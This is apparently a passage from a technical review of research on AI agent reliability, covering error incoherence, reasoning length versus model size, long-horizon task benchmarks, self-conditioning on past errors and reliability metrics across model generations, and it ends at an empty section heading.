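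Model providers let users choose a reasoning budget, which controls how much a model may think before it answers. Varying this budget gives some evidence on whether longer reasoning causes incoherence. Larger budgets made the models more accurate on GPQA and slightly lowered incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself caused incoherence, larger budgets should have increased it. Unusually long reasoning seems more likely to be a symptom of a model's trouble with a question. The researchers suspect that larger budgets help by leaving room for backtracking and correction, but providers don't publish how the budgets work. Counting how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning, as a rough sign of backtracking, gave no clear answer.

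Reasoning length can help predict failure even if it doesn't cause it, but less than the results suggest at first. Longer and shorter runs at the same question were about equally accurate, so an operator who stopped every unusually long run would catch few extra failures. A task's average reasoning length is more informative, because accuracy falls as it rises and it tends to be similar across models. The researchers used Qwen3-32B to sort questions for the smaller Qwen3 models, and also found positive correlations between models from different companies. An operator could therefore run a cheap model on a task first and use its reasoning length as a rough estimate of difficulty.

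Human judgments of difficulty were not a substitute for reasoning length. On GPQA, average reasoning length was about the same across the three categories that people labeled hardest. Human time therefore may not predict scatter as well as reasoning length did here.

### The effect of model size

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about them. On the questions with short reasoning, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent. On those with the longest reasoning, incoherence tended to rise with size, though noisily. Results on GPQA were similar. On the hardest MMLU questions, incoherence also rose with size in the Gemma 3 family, but not in Llama 3.

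An appendix compares the two predictors directly, using a regression that predicts the logarithm of incoherence from the logarithms of reasoning length and model size, fitted separately for GPQA and MMLU. In both, reasoning length predicted incoherence far better than model size did. Reasoning length did not differ much between model sizes, so the result isn't a side effect of larger models reasoning at greater length.

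This regression is the study's most direct evidence on whether difficulty or scale is the better predictor, and it favours difficulty. But it covers question answering by only one model family, and its measure of difficulty is available only after a model has worked on the question. It also predicts the share of error that is random rather than the amount of random error, and the two can move in opposite directions.

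RobertM (2026) made that point in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, using a hypothetical model whose variance is 0.001 and whose bias is 0.000001. The model hardly ever errs, but it would count as extremely incoherent because nearly all of its error is random. A model that always gives the same wrong output would count as perfectly coherent. The Qwen3 results show a milder form of this pattern. Larger models had lower bias and lower variance even on the hardest questions, but incoherence rose there because variance fell more slowly than bias.

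Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, worked out why the measure behaves this way. In the tests of different model sizes, each run gave a single letter, so its probabilities were 1 for one option and practically 0 for the rest. The geometric mean of such answers lands almost entirely on the most common one. If m is the share of runs that give the model's most common answer and g is the share that give the correct answer, then on a single question

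error incoherence ≈ (1 − m) / (1 − g)

When the most common answer is correct, m equals g and the ratio is about 1, however rarely the model errs. Graham and colleagues used the original study's code to score invented answers. A model that is right eight times out of nine scored 1.000, and one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125. A model that spreads its answers evenly over three options scored 0.940, so by this measure it is less incoherent than the model that is usually right.

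Over a whole set of questions, the measure is roughly the number of answers that depart from the model's usual one, divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose two models answer ten questions ten times each:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same wrong answer | 5 questions | 1 question |
| Usually right, with occasional slips | 5 questions (2 slips each) | 5 questions (1 slip each) |
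| Always right | none | 4 questions |
| Departures from the usual answer | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 15 |
| Error incoherence | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The larger model makes half as many random errors and a quarter as many errors overall, so its incoherence, the share of errors that are random, is twice as high. It has learned to answer most of the questions that the smaller model always got wrong, and those consistent errors had kept the smaller model's incoherence low. Graham and colleagues argue that this effect alone could produce the reported trend in incoherence with model size.

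They then returned to the three open-weight families and measured inconsistency in four other ways on the hardest fifth of MMLU: how widely the answers spread, how often two answers to the same question differ, how often an answer departs from the usual one, and how often the model misses a question that it usually gets right. All four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in every family, and the same was true on GPQA. These measures are better for judging how often a rerun would change the outcome, and they show that bigger models are steadier on a fixed set of questions. An operator who gives a better model harder work won't necessarily see that benefit, since harder work can raise the variance again.

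This criticism does not undermine the finding about reasoning length. Accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, so the quirk in the ratio should usually lower incoherence on those questions, but incoherence rose. Mistakes in the answer key might explain part of that rise, but they could not explain why the variance itself grew. A capable model will contradict a wrong key in every run, and on easy questions such cases could make up much of the small remaining error.

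#### The optimizer experiment and the survey

Sohl-Dickstein disputed RobertM's summary that coherence mostly improved or stayed the same as models grew, saying that two of the study's three tests showed a robust positive relation between intelligence and incoherence and that only the test on language models gave mixed results. In one of those two, the optimizer experiment, larger networks came closer to the correct target on average, but the scatter of their end points shrank much more slowly, so variance made up a growing share of their error.

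However, that variance comes from different starting points, not from repeated runs. The researchers had each network always choose its most probable output, so the same starting point would lead to the same end point every time. In the terms used earlier, this is closer to variance between tasks, and it can't show whether a larger agent would give different results when it repeats one task.

The other positive result came from a survey of 11 raters in Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 essay. One group ranked 60 AI models, organisms, people and institutions by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence, meaning how far each behaves as though it pursues a single set of goals. The entities that seemed smarter also seemed less coherent. However, a large company may well look incoherent by that standard and still do its work reliably. For deployed agents, the mixed results from actual language models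 matter more than either positive result.

Sohl-Dickstein described the relation between intelligence and incoherence as complex and held that greater intelligence does not consistently reduce incoherence on fixed tasks. He called the relation between task length and incoherence extremely robust. RobertM thought the study could fairly have reported the result on length.

### The technical term and the everyday one

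Much of the dispute was about the word "incoherent". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent contradicts itself or works against its own aims. The measure captures neither, because it is computed only from the results of separate runs. An agent that follows one sensible plan throughout but occasionally slips can have an incoherence near 1, and one that rambles but always reaches the same wrong answer will have an incoherence near 0. Bias isn't evidence of a bad goal either, because a model that has learned a false fact will also give the same wrong answer every time.

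The researchers accepted part of this criticism. One of them replied to RobertM that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results implied for AI safety. They changed "incoherence" to "error incoherence" in the paper, and "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent" in the blog post. Sohl-Dickstein explained that the new version separates the share of error due to variance from how often models err and how consistent their successful runs are. He apologized for their haste in writing the original post.

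Hägele and colleagues kept a softened form of their main conclusion, that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of an unintended goal. Their experiments can't settle this because they used questions with known answers and code with tests, which gave the models little reason or opportunity to pursue a hidden aim. The researchers list the need for well-defined targets among the limits of their method.

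Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, discusses that limit as a governance concern. She argues that tests of consistency won't catch systems that stay consistent and pass their checks while their outputs gradually stop matching reality. Kinne, who founded a company that offers a way to detect such drift, somewhat understates what the decomposition can do. Its bias term compares answers with the truth, so it can reveal a consistently wrong system when somebody knows the right answer. Many deployed agents work on tasks where nobody knows the right answer, so their operators can measure variance by repeating runs but can't measure bias directly.

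Variance can also have several causes, which need different fixes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, suggests that an agent may lose track of an instruction it read much earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or weigh the right information badly. To test for the first, the post proposes repeating the forgotten instruction just before the critical decision and seeing whether the failure disappears. Its author predicts that most incoherence at long lengths has this cause, but did not run the test.

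### Evidence from newer models

Later studies of newer models measure related things rather than repeating the experiment on length. Graham and colleagues put 175 questions to 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, asking each model every question 20 times. They chose clear questions with either high stakes or an obvious right answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, grouped each set of 20 answers into positions that one speaker could not sincerely hold at the same time.

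The 16 models rarely contradicted themselves. Their answers expressed the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question on average, and depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of questions. Answers from a version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had trained to write insecure code expressed the equivalent of about 2.4 positions. A narrow round of extra training can therefore reduce consistency far more than any difference in size among these commercial models.

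These results don't refute the finding on reasoning length, because the questions were short, the models had no tools, and most ran with reasoning switched off. Graham and colleagues designed the test to flag only glaring contradictions, so a good score doesn't prove that a model is consistent. But the results make it hard to argue that current models are erratic in general. When their answers vary, the cause may be difficulty, an unclear question, or the lack of any real preference.

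*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on reworded versions of the same questions. Larger models were more accurate and changed their answers less often. Turning on long reasoning also improved both, though answers still changed often.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, measured how often the preferences of GPT-5.4 models were consistently ordered. For example, a model that prefers one option to another should still prefer it after that option is improved. The smallest version met this kind of standard 58.2% of the time with reasoning on, compared with 41.3% for the standard version with reasoning off. Reasoning helped at every size, but larger versions were not reliably more consistent than smaller ones. Because the study tests consistency between related choices, it provides little evidence about repeated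 runs. Still, it supports the same conclusion as the experiment on budgets, that giving a model room to reason tends to make it more consistent, even though models are least consistent on the questions that draw out the longest reasoning.

### Combining several runs

Scatter has a standard remedy, which is to average it out. If the runs are independent, the average of E answers has the same bias as a single answer and 1/E of the variance V:

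error = bias² + V/E

Hägele and colleagues checked this by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaging them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size and the bias did not change, so incoherence fell.

How much this helps depends on whether the error is random or consistent. In the earlier example, the model that picked the right answer eight times out of ten had an error of 0.40, and averaging four answers would cut it to 0.16. The model that picked the same wrong answer eight times out of ten would improve only from 1.60 to 1.36. Taking the majority of five independent answers would raise the first model's accuracy from 80% to 94% but lower the second's from 20% to 6%.

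Actions from several agent runs are harder to combine than answers. A program can average probabilities or count votes, but not average two database migrations. Tests can choose between several versions of a piece of code, but a later run can't undo a sent email or an issued refund. Hägele and colleagues recognize this limit and expect other forms of error correction to reduce variance similarly.

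Agreement between runs can also give false reassurance. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes an experiment in which Tan and colleagues drew 15 answers per question and looked for cases where all of them were wrong in the same way. They tested a detector that flags a likely error when the answers differ widely in meaning. It scored 0.88 for errors that varied between runs and 0.46 for errors that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The unanimous errors stayed as common or became more common as models grew. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* adds that switching on reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent, so the failures that remain in a larger reasoning model may be ones that rerunning it wouldn't reveal.

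## Experiments that vary task length and model size together

The clearest results on reasoning length and model size came from exam questions, but companies mostly deploy agents on tasks that take many actions. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks of this kind in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks into four bands by estimated human time: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and more than 2 hours. A short software task might be fixing one indexing error, and a very long one might be porting a program from Python 2 to Python 3. Each model attempted every task three times in each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

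The table gives pass@1 in the simpler scaffold, where the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result.

| Model | Parameters | Short | Medium | Long | Very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 94% | 96% | 79% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 93% | 93% | 85% | 80% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 229 billion | 94% | 94% | 82% | 83% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | not stated | 95% | 90% | 79% | 67% |
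| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 75% | 44% | 37% | 55% |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 81% | 60% | 44% | 52% |
| Qwen3 30B | 30 billion | 76% | 48% | 22% | 34% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24 billion | 74% | 53% | 63% | 56% |
| Mistral Nemo | 12 billion | 54% | 12% | 12% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 25% | 9% | 2% | 8% |

Average pass@1 fell from 76% on short tasks to 52% on very long ones. It varied much more between models, from 8% to 83% on very long tasks. The model accounts for 82% of the variance among the table's 40 figures, the length band for 12%, and differences in how models respond to length for 6%.

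That result favours the model, but it depends on which models are compared. The ten include Llama 3.1 8B, which few companies would consider for a two-hour job. Among the four strongest models, the split reverses, with 81% for length and 7% for the model. The model is therefore the more useful predictor for a buyer choosing among all ten, but task length is more useful once the buyer has narrowed the choice to the best four.

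Neither task length nor model size predicts the outcome of a single run well. By the law of total variance, the model and the length band together account for about 35% of the variance in whether a run succeeds, and about 6% among the four strongest models. The rest comes from chance and from differences between tasks in the same band, such as the kind of work involved.

### Where size and human time mislead

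Among the nine models with stated sizes, the correlation between the logarithm of the parameter count and pass@1 on very long tasks is about 0.9. This correlation comes mostly from the gaps between small, medium-sized and very large models. MiniMax did slightly better on very long tasks than Kimi, which has more than four times as many parameters. The models also differ in maker, age and training, so the correlation can't isolate the effect of size.

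A buyer could not have used parameter counts or short-task scores to predict how Llama 3.3 70B and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small would compare on longer tasks. The two models were almost level on short tasks. On software tasks of more than half an hour, Mistral succeeded in 70% of runs and Llama in 12%. On web research tasks of the same length, Llama was ahead, by 68% to 46%.

Human time misleads in a different way. Khanal and colleagues split every task into three to six weighted subtasks and gave partial credit for those completed, which they call the Graceful Degradation Score. For a slow database query, for example, finding the cause earns 0.25, a working fix 0.35, and preserving the data and passing the tests 0.20 each. Averaged over all ten models, the scores were:

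| Kind of work | Short | Medium | Long | Very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The number of actions probably explains much of the contrast. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, because an agent can load a whole file in one call while a person has to read every page. Software tasks of the same human length need 15 to 25 calls. For models like these, a two-hour document job is therefore probably not much riskier than a five-minute one.

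Khanal and colleagues also argue that success falls faster than the s^T model predicts, because errors lead to more errors. They assume that a long task has four times as many steps as a short one, so an agent that solves 76% of short tasks should solve 0.76⁴, or 33%, of long ones. Qwen3 30B solved only 22%. But eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than this calculation predicts. The fourfold ratio is also arbitrary, since long tasks take humans far more than four times as long as short ones and, for document work, require far fewer than four times as many actions.

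The scaffold's limits may have caused some failures on long tasks. A run could use at most 120,000 tokens of input, and the program stopped any run that repeated the same call three times within six steps. Runs also had a step limit, which the paper gives as 50 in one place and 70 in another. An agent is more likely to reach one of these limits before finishing if the task is long. The second scaffold let agents save notes, which took up extra steps and space in the prompt. It did not improve any model's partial-credit score on the longer tasks, and Kimi's fell from 0.85 to 0.71.

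### The Variance Amplification Factor

Khanal and colleagues wanted to know whether longer tasks make results more variable. Their Variance Amplification Factor (VAF) compares how much pass@1 varies from task to task in the longer and shorter halves of the benchmark:

VAF = Var(pass@1 over long and very long tasks) / Var(pass@1 over short and medium tasks)

The four strongest models had VAFs between 2.37 and 2.60, and the four weakest had VAFs below 1. Khanal and colleagues conclude that a high VAF is a sign of capability rather than instability. The variance formula p(1 − p) explains the pattern. Strong models solve nearly all the shorter tasks, so their results there vary little, but they fail the longer ones often enough to create some variance. Weak models have mixed results on the shorter tasks and nearly always fail the longer ones, so their results vary less on the longer tasks.

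The average pass rates alone nearly reproduce the measure. The last column below shows p(1 − p) for the longer tasks divided by p(1 − p) for the shorter ones, where p is the model's average success rate on each set of tasks.

| Model | Shorter tasks | Longer tasks | VAF | Ratio from pass rates alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.48 | 2.82 |
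| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The VAF adds little information beyond the pass rates, and it can't show whether an agent is erratic. Khanal and colleagues describe it in one passage as measuring variability between runs, but the formula takes the variance over tasks. An agent that always solved the same 83% of long tasks could have a high VAF with no variance between runs.

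They also advise buyers to prefer models with both high success on long tasks and a high VAF. Preferring a high VAF can favor the agent that is worse at long tasks. An agent that solves 95% of tasks at every length would have a VAF of about 1, while one that solves 99% of shorter tasks and 80% of longer ones would have a VAF of about 16.

The experiment collected some evidence on consistency, since every model ran every task three times. Three runs are too few to judge consistency on a single task, because an agent with a 50% chance of success will get the same result all three times in a quarter of cases. Averaging over many tasks could still show whether run-to-run variance rises with task length. Khanal and colleagues define a Reliability Decay Curve as pass^k against task length, which would measure consistency, but they plot pass@1 instead.

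### The meltdown measure

The last of their four metrics, the Meltdown Onset Point, is meant to find the moment when an agent stops making sensible progress. It looks at the last five tool calls and computes the entropy of the mix of tools:

H = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the share of calls that went to tool i. Entropy is zero if all five calls use the same tool and 2.32 bits if all five use different ones. The program flags a meltdown when entropy exceeds 1.711 bits and has risen over the last five calls.

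On very long tasks, it flagged 19% of DeepSeek's runs and 13% of MiniMax's, but no more than 4% of any other model's. Khanal and colleagues call this a paradox, because those two models had the best partial-credit scores. They suggest that stronger models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes break down.

A simpler explanation is that the measure detects variety in tool use. Five calls to three different tools give at most 1.52 bits, so a flag requires at least four different tools in five calls. A competent programmer might well use four, by listing the files, reading one, editing it and running the tests. An agent stuck calling the same tool repeatedly would have an entropy of zero and escape detection. The researchers set the threshold from 1,590 runs on short tasks and left a comparison with hand-labelled meltdowns to later work. Until somebody makes that comparison, the result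 is weak evidence that strong models break down more often, and the measure is a poor basis for deciding when to stop a run.

### Long execution under controlled conditions

Tasks in different length bands also differ in content, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of length. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem with their running-total task, in which the model repeats the same step every turn. It looks up the number for one word and adds it to the total, which requires no planning or outside knowledge.

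With reasoning off, all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. The number of turns a model could complete grew with size in both families, with no sign of levelling off. Larger models therefore did much better on long tasks even when they were barely better on a single step. The models were also nearly perfect at lookups alone and additions alone, but made mistakes when they had to do both while keeping track of the total.

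Sinha and colleagues scored each turn against the model's own previous total, so a single early error alone could not explain the fall in accuracy per turn. They call the loss of accuracy caused by a model's own earlier mistakes self-conditioning. It affected even models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, although these were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors.

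The planted errors are stronger evidence than the common observation that errors cluster in the same runs, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a difficult task can cause both early and later errors. Sinha and colleagues changed the history but kept the task the same, which comes close to a proper intervention.

Reasoning mattered more than size, since it protected the Qwen3 models even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible cause is that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than plausible continuations. Another is that the scaffold removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have led the model to reason about each turn from scratch.

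Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 failed to add four numbers, while R1, the reasoning version, could add over 100. At 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one turn and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. With reasoning on and ten words per turn, larger models still lasted for more turns than smaller ones.

To see whether self-conditioning affects agents on realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three benchmarks. They judged that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools, 33% on a shopping benchmark and 48% on a simulated household. These are rough estimates, because an agent failing for another reason may also repeat itself. The running-total task also leaves out planning. In more than 3,100 runs with GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, *The Long-Horizon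 Task Mirage?* (2026) found that planning errors and forgotten information came to dominate failures as tasks got longer.

### Whether reasoning removes the effect of past errors

Later experiments suggest that reasoning only partly fixes this. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems, each with a wrong solution, and told them to check that solution before writing their own. The table shows accuracy on 13 of the harder problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

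| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 67% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 52% | 19% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 20% |

The larger gpt-oss model was much more robust than the smaller one, but the two Qwen3 models lost about the same amount of performance. The strongest models lost little. Most models still did worse when the prompt said that the draft was wrong, so failing to notice the error does not fully explain the drop. The design is harsher than Sinha and colleagues' design in one respect, because the wrong draft addresses the same problem that the model has to solve.

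In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) repeated a question in conversations that already contained a wrong answer from the assistant. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all did worse than in a fresh conversation, and often repeated the mistake. A second attempt in the same conversation is therefore not an independent run, so an operator who estimates a retry's chance of success from pass@1 will be too optimistic.

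Starting afresh avoids the old mistakes but can remove information the agent needs. In the running-total task, keeping only the most recent turns helped, because the latest total contains everything the next step requires. Mittal found the opposite on tasks such as tracking several account balances, where shortening the history made the success rate fall faster as tasks got longer.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, found that a model's reasoning from earlier turns can be essential to its success. They had gpt-oss-120b compute a cryptographic checksum through 196 tool calls, each of which depended on earlier results. With the model's reasoning kept in the context, 34 runs on their main provider produced an answer, and 21 of those answers were exactly right. Another 71 runs produced no answer, many because they collapsed early. When the scaffold removed the earlier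 reasoning, success collapsed, although the model and the task were the same. On another provider serving the same model, only two of 73 runs produced an answer and both were wrong, a difference that neither task length nor model size can explain.

An outside record of the task's state may be safer than the model's own history. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process and number up to 400 simple records. Serval replaced one number in the history with a wrong one, and the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the correct number came before each later record, all 20 runs recovered within two steps. The reminder came from a program that knew the right answer, which a deployed system might not have.

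### Comparisons within model families

Comparing models from one family is a fairer test of size, since they usually have similar training. Mittal's tool-use task allows a small comparison of this kind. The agent follows a hidden chain in which each tool call reveals where to go next. The figures are the share of runs that succeeded.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
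| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

Every model succeeded at two steps, so size made no difference there. It made a very large difference at eight steps, but by 16 the larger models had lost their advantage. The small model appeared to lead at 16 steps, though this may be chance, since the figures look like fractions of 15 runs. The general pattern fits the s^T model, which predicts that a larger model helps most on tasks that are too long for the smaller model but not for the larger one.

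*Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) tested newer models on long lists of simple operations, such as sums and sorting, with reasoning turned off. It varied list length and the difficulty of each operation separately. As the combined input and output grew from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, average accuracy per item fell by 63% in relative terms. Making each operation harder lowered accuracy by 40%.

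The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 fell from 88% to 44% at the greatest length, where it was only three percentage points above the 35-billion-parameter version. By that measure, length mattered far more than size. But the larger version got every item right in 11 of 240 documents, while the smaller one did so in two. An operator who needs whole documents to be correct would get about five times as many usable ones from the larger version, but would still have to reject 95% of its output.

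Serval's experiment also covered several sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning off. Part of the task was to spot records that had appeared earlier. After step 173, the chance of a first error in spotting them was 1.3% per step for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.16% at 14 billion and 0.05% at 32 billion. Counting errors of every kind, the largest model tended to fail early or not at all, with five of its 20 runs failing within 25 steps and six never failing. If that pattern held up, task length would predict failure less well for larger models, but Serval regards it as tentative.

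*Fara-1.5* (2026) found that, among agents that operate a computer, larger models succeeded more often overall. Among runs with the same number of steps, however, size made little difference except in the longest runs, where larger models did better. Small models took more steps largely because they failed more often, and a failing agent keeps acting, so these results don't show that length causes failure. Operators can use the number of steps as a warning during a run, but not to identify risky tasks beforehand.

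*InteractiveWorld* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring length from a reference solution. Eight models attempted 120 tasks of six types, and success fell with length in 45 of the 48 combinations of model and task type. Longer tasks may still be harder for other reasons. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes measuring a model on the separate stages of a long task, predicting its success on the whole task, and comparing the prediction with full runs. Zhao's paired arithmetic problems are a simple version of this test.

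### Evidence from current agents

The effect of length persists in the strongest commercial models, whose sizes are mostly unknown. In *APPSim-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of phone apps, every model did worse on tasks with more steps. The best model also changed with task length. GPT-5.5 led on the shortest tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 on those of medium length, and Gemini 3 Pro on the longest, with a score of only 33%.

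*ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests newer models on writing code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event triggers the next. In one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell much less in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding scaffold. Claude Fable 5.1's score dropped sharply at around five steps in the basic setup but declined more gradually in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold. The effect of length therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, which a company can change without buying a larger model.

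More reasoning doesn't always help on long tasks. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) asks models to choose between options partway through a longer piece of work, and they are less accurate when the consequences come later. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The models reasoned longest about the choices they got wrong most often, so they may have detected the difficulty without being able to resolve it. The running-total task gave models everything they needed to work out the answer, whereas the evidence that decides these choices appears only in the later work.

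## Reliability measured across models and generations

Agents do worse on longer tasks, but that doesn't show whether newer models are more consistent from run to run. To find out, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, spanning about 24 months from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

The tasks were 165 GAIA questions at three levels of difficulty and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them. Every agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each agent finished, they also asked it how confident it was in its result.

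From these runs they computed twelve measures in four groups: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety. Their overall reliability score averages the first three groups and leaves out safety, because an average can hide rare disasters, such as catastrophic harm from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

### Outcome consistency

For a task that an agent solves with probability p, outcome consistency is

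(2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p)

This is run-to-run variance turned upside down and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent's score is the average over its tasks.

| Chance of success (p) | Outcome consistency | Average estimate from five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is higher because five runs sometimes give the same result by chance. In the first section's example, Agent A, which always fails the same ten tasks, would score 1, while Agent B, which fails each task one time in ten, would score 0.64.

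An agent that fails every task also scores a perfect 1. Rabanser and colleagues hold that even a weak system can be highly reliable within its limits. Some of their other measures are undefined for an agent that never succeeds. Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, which would be zero divided by zero, and discrimination can't be calculated without at least one success to compare with the failures. The researchers list as a limitation that their way of separating reliability from capability may suit some settings better than others.

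The problem also affects agents that sometimes succeed. If an agent's average success rate is μ, its outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2μ − 1)². This minimum is 0.64 for an agent that solves 10% of tasks and zero for one that solves half. A model can therefore become less consistent because it now sometimes solves tasks it used to always fail.

In one passage, Rabanser and colleagues describe the measure as normalized by the largest variance possible at the agent's accuracy. That version would remove the floor, and would equal the share of variance that lies between tasks. The published formula instead divides by 0.25 whatever the accuracy. (An early preprint also misstated the calculation, which readers spotted, so anyone quoting its consistency figures should check them against the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML.)

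### Two years of new models

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, though they say benchmark difficulty or their protocol may also contribute.

Calibration and safety improved noticeably, while outcome consistency stayed low across all models. Most models handled broken tools and changed formats well. Models differed much more on reworded requests, so testing consistency with identical prompts will miss some of the variation real users cause. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Rabanser and colleagues read this as a sign that planning is less stable than the choice of actions.

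The flat trend is weaker evidence about unpredictable outcomes than it seems, because outcome consistency makes up only one ninth of the overall score. Another ninth measures how similar an agent's actions are across runs, so an agent scores lower if it reaches the right result by a different route each time. Another two ninths come from the tests with broken tools and changed formats, where most models were already near the maximum and had little room to improve.

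### Size and difficulty

Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller models were often equally or more consistent. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a summary by the same team, attributes the consistency result to larger models having more ways to solve a task. The paper only suggests this explanation, and others are possible.

A small model that fails most tasks will score well on outcome consistency because its results rarely vary. Differences in temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness a model uses when it picks its next word, may also affect the comparison. The researchers set it to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer the setting and ran on their providers' defaults. Older small models such as GPT-4o mini may therefore have run with less randomness than recent large ones. Temperature can't fully explain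 the difference, because reasoning models were still generally more reliable than the others. The models' sizes are also uncertain, because the models are closed and the comparison probably relies on product tiers such as Haiku and Opus.

Graham and colleagues found that larger open-weight models were steadier on a fixed set of exam questions. That seems to contradict this result, but the two studies measure consistency differently. On an exam, a weak model that picks B in one run and C in the next is inconsistent even if both answers are wrong. An agent that fails a task in five different ways gets a consistency score of 1, because the outcome is the same each time.

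Across GAIA's three difficulty levels, Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency usually moved in one direction, rising with difficulty for some models and falling for others. It was not usually lowest at medium difficulty, even though run-to-run variance peaks at 50% success. The formula can produce both the rise and the fall, as these made-up agents show. Each agent is equally likely to succeed on every task at a given level.

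| Agent | Level 1: success, consistency | Level 2: success, consistency | Level 3: success, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50%, 0 | 30%, 0.16 | 10%, 0.64 |
| Middling | 80%, 0.36 | 50%, 0 | 20%, 0.36 |
| Strong | 95%, 0.81 | 80%, 0.36 | 60%, 0.04 |

Only the middling agent's results vary most on tasks of medium difficulty. The real models may differ for other reasons too, but an operator who doesn't know how often an agent succeeds at harder tasks cannot assume that its results on them will vary more.

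Difficulty had a clearer effect on resource use. On harder tasks, the resources most models used varied more from run to run, and Gemini and many Claude models took more actions. Robustness was not systematically related to difficulty.

### Repeated runs of newer agents

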